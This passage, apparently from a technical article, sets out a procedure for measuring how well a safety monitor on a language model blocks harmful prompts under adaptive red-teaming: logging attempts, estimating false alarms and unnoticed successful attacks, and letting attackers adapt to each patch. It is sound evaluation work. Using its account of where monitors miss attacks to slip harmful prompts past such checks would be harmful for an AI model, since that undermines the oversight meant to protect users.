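A level prompt curve is better evidence, but it could mean that the patches are working, that the attackers have left, or that the developer has stopped finding successful attacks. The number of attempts helps to separate these explanations. If attackers made 10,000 attempts in a month and careful review found no misses, the patches are probably working against those attacks. If they made no attempts, the level curve isn't evidence of whether the patches work.

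### A procedure for measuring

A developer who wants a record that can be compared with a bound could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the rules of counting.** Before the first attack, write down the narrow and wide borders between families, the rule for prompts that combine techniques, and the policy that decides which prompts are harmful. If there is a bound to test, also write down the hypothesis class, the learner and the kind of feedback that its proof assumes.

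2. **Log every attempt, including the failures.** For each prompt, record when it arrived, which version of the monitor judged it, what label the monitor gave, whether the model answered, when the true label became known and when the resulting patch entered service. These times are needed for the delay factor and for the count of mistakes made after earlier corrections.

3. **Check both kinds of error.** Have reviewers read a random sample of blocked prompts. If they check 1% and find six harmless ones, the monitor has probably raised about 600 false alarms. To estimate how many successful attacks go unnoticed, have testers get some attacks through without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find 40 of 50, a log with 120 missed attacks suggests a true number near 150. This estimate will be too low if real attackers hide better than the testers do.

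4. **Let the attackers adapt.** After each patch, give them access to the new monitor and a fixed number of attempts, and tell at least some of them how the developer makes patches. Montasser and colleagues' bound allows an attacker who knows the current classifier, so a test against old prompts alone is easier than the situation it covers. Run the fixed test set as well, because it shows whether a patch has undone an earlier one.

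5. **Report all three counts.** Plot the running totals of missed prompts, techniques and families against the number of attempts, and mark each patch and change of policy. Show false alarms separately and in the total. Give the family count under both the narrow and the wide borders, together with the number of attempts in each family, so that readers can tell a family that the monitor now stops from one that attackers have stopped using.
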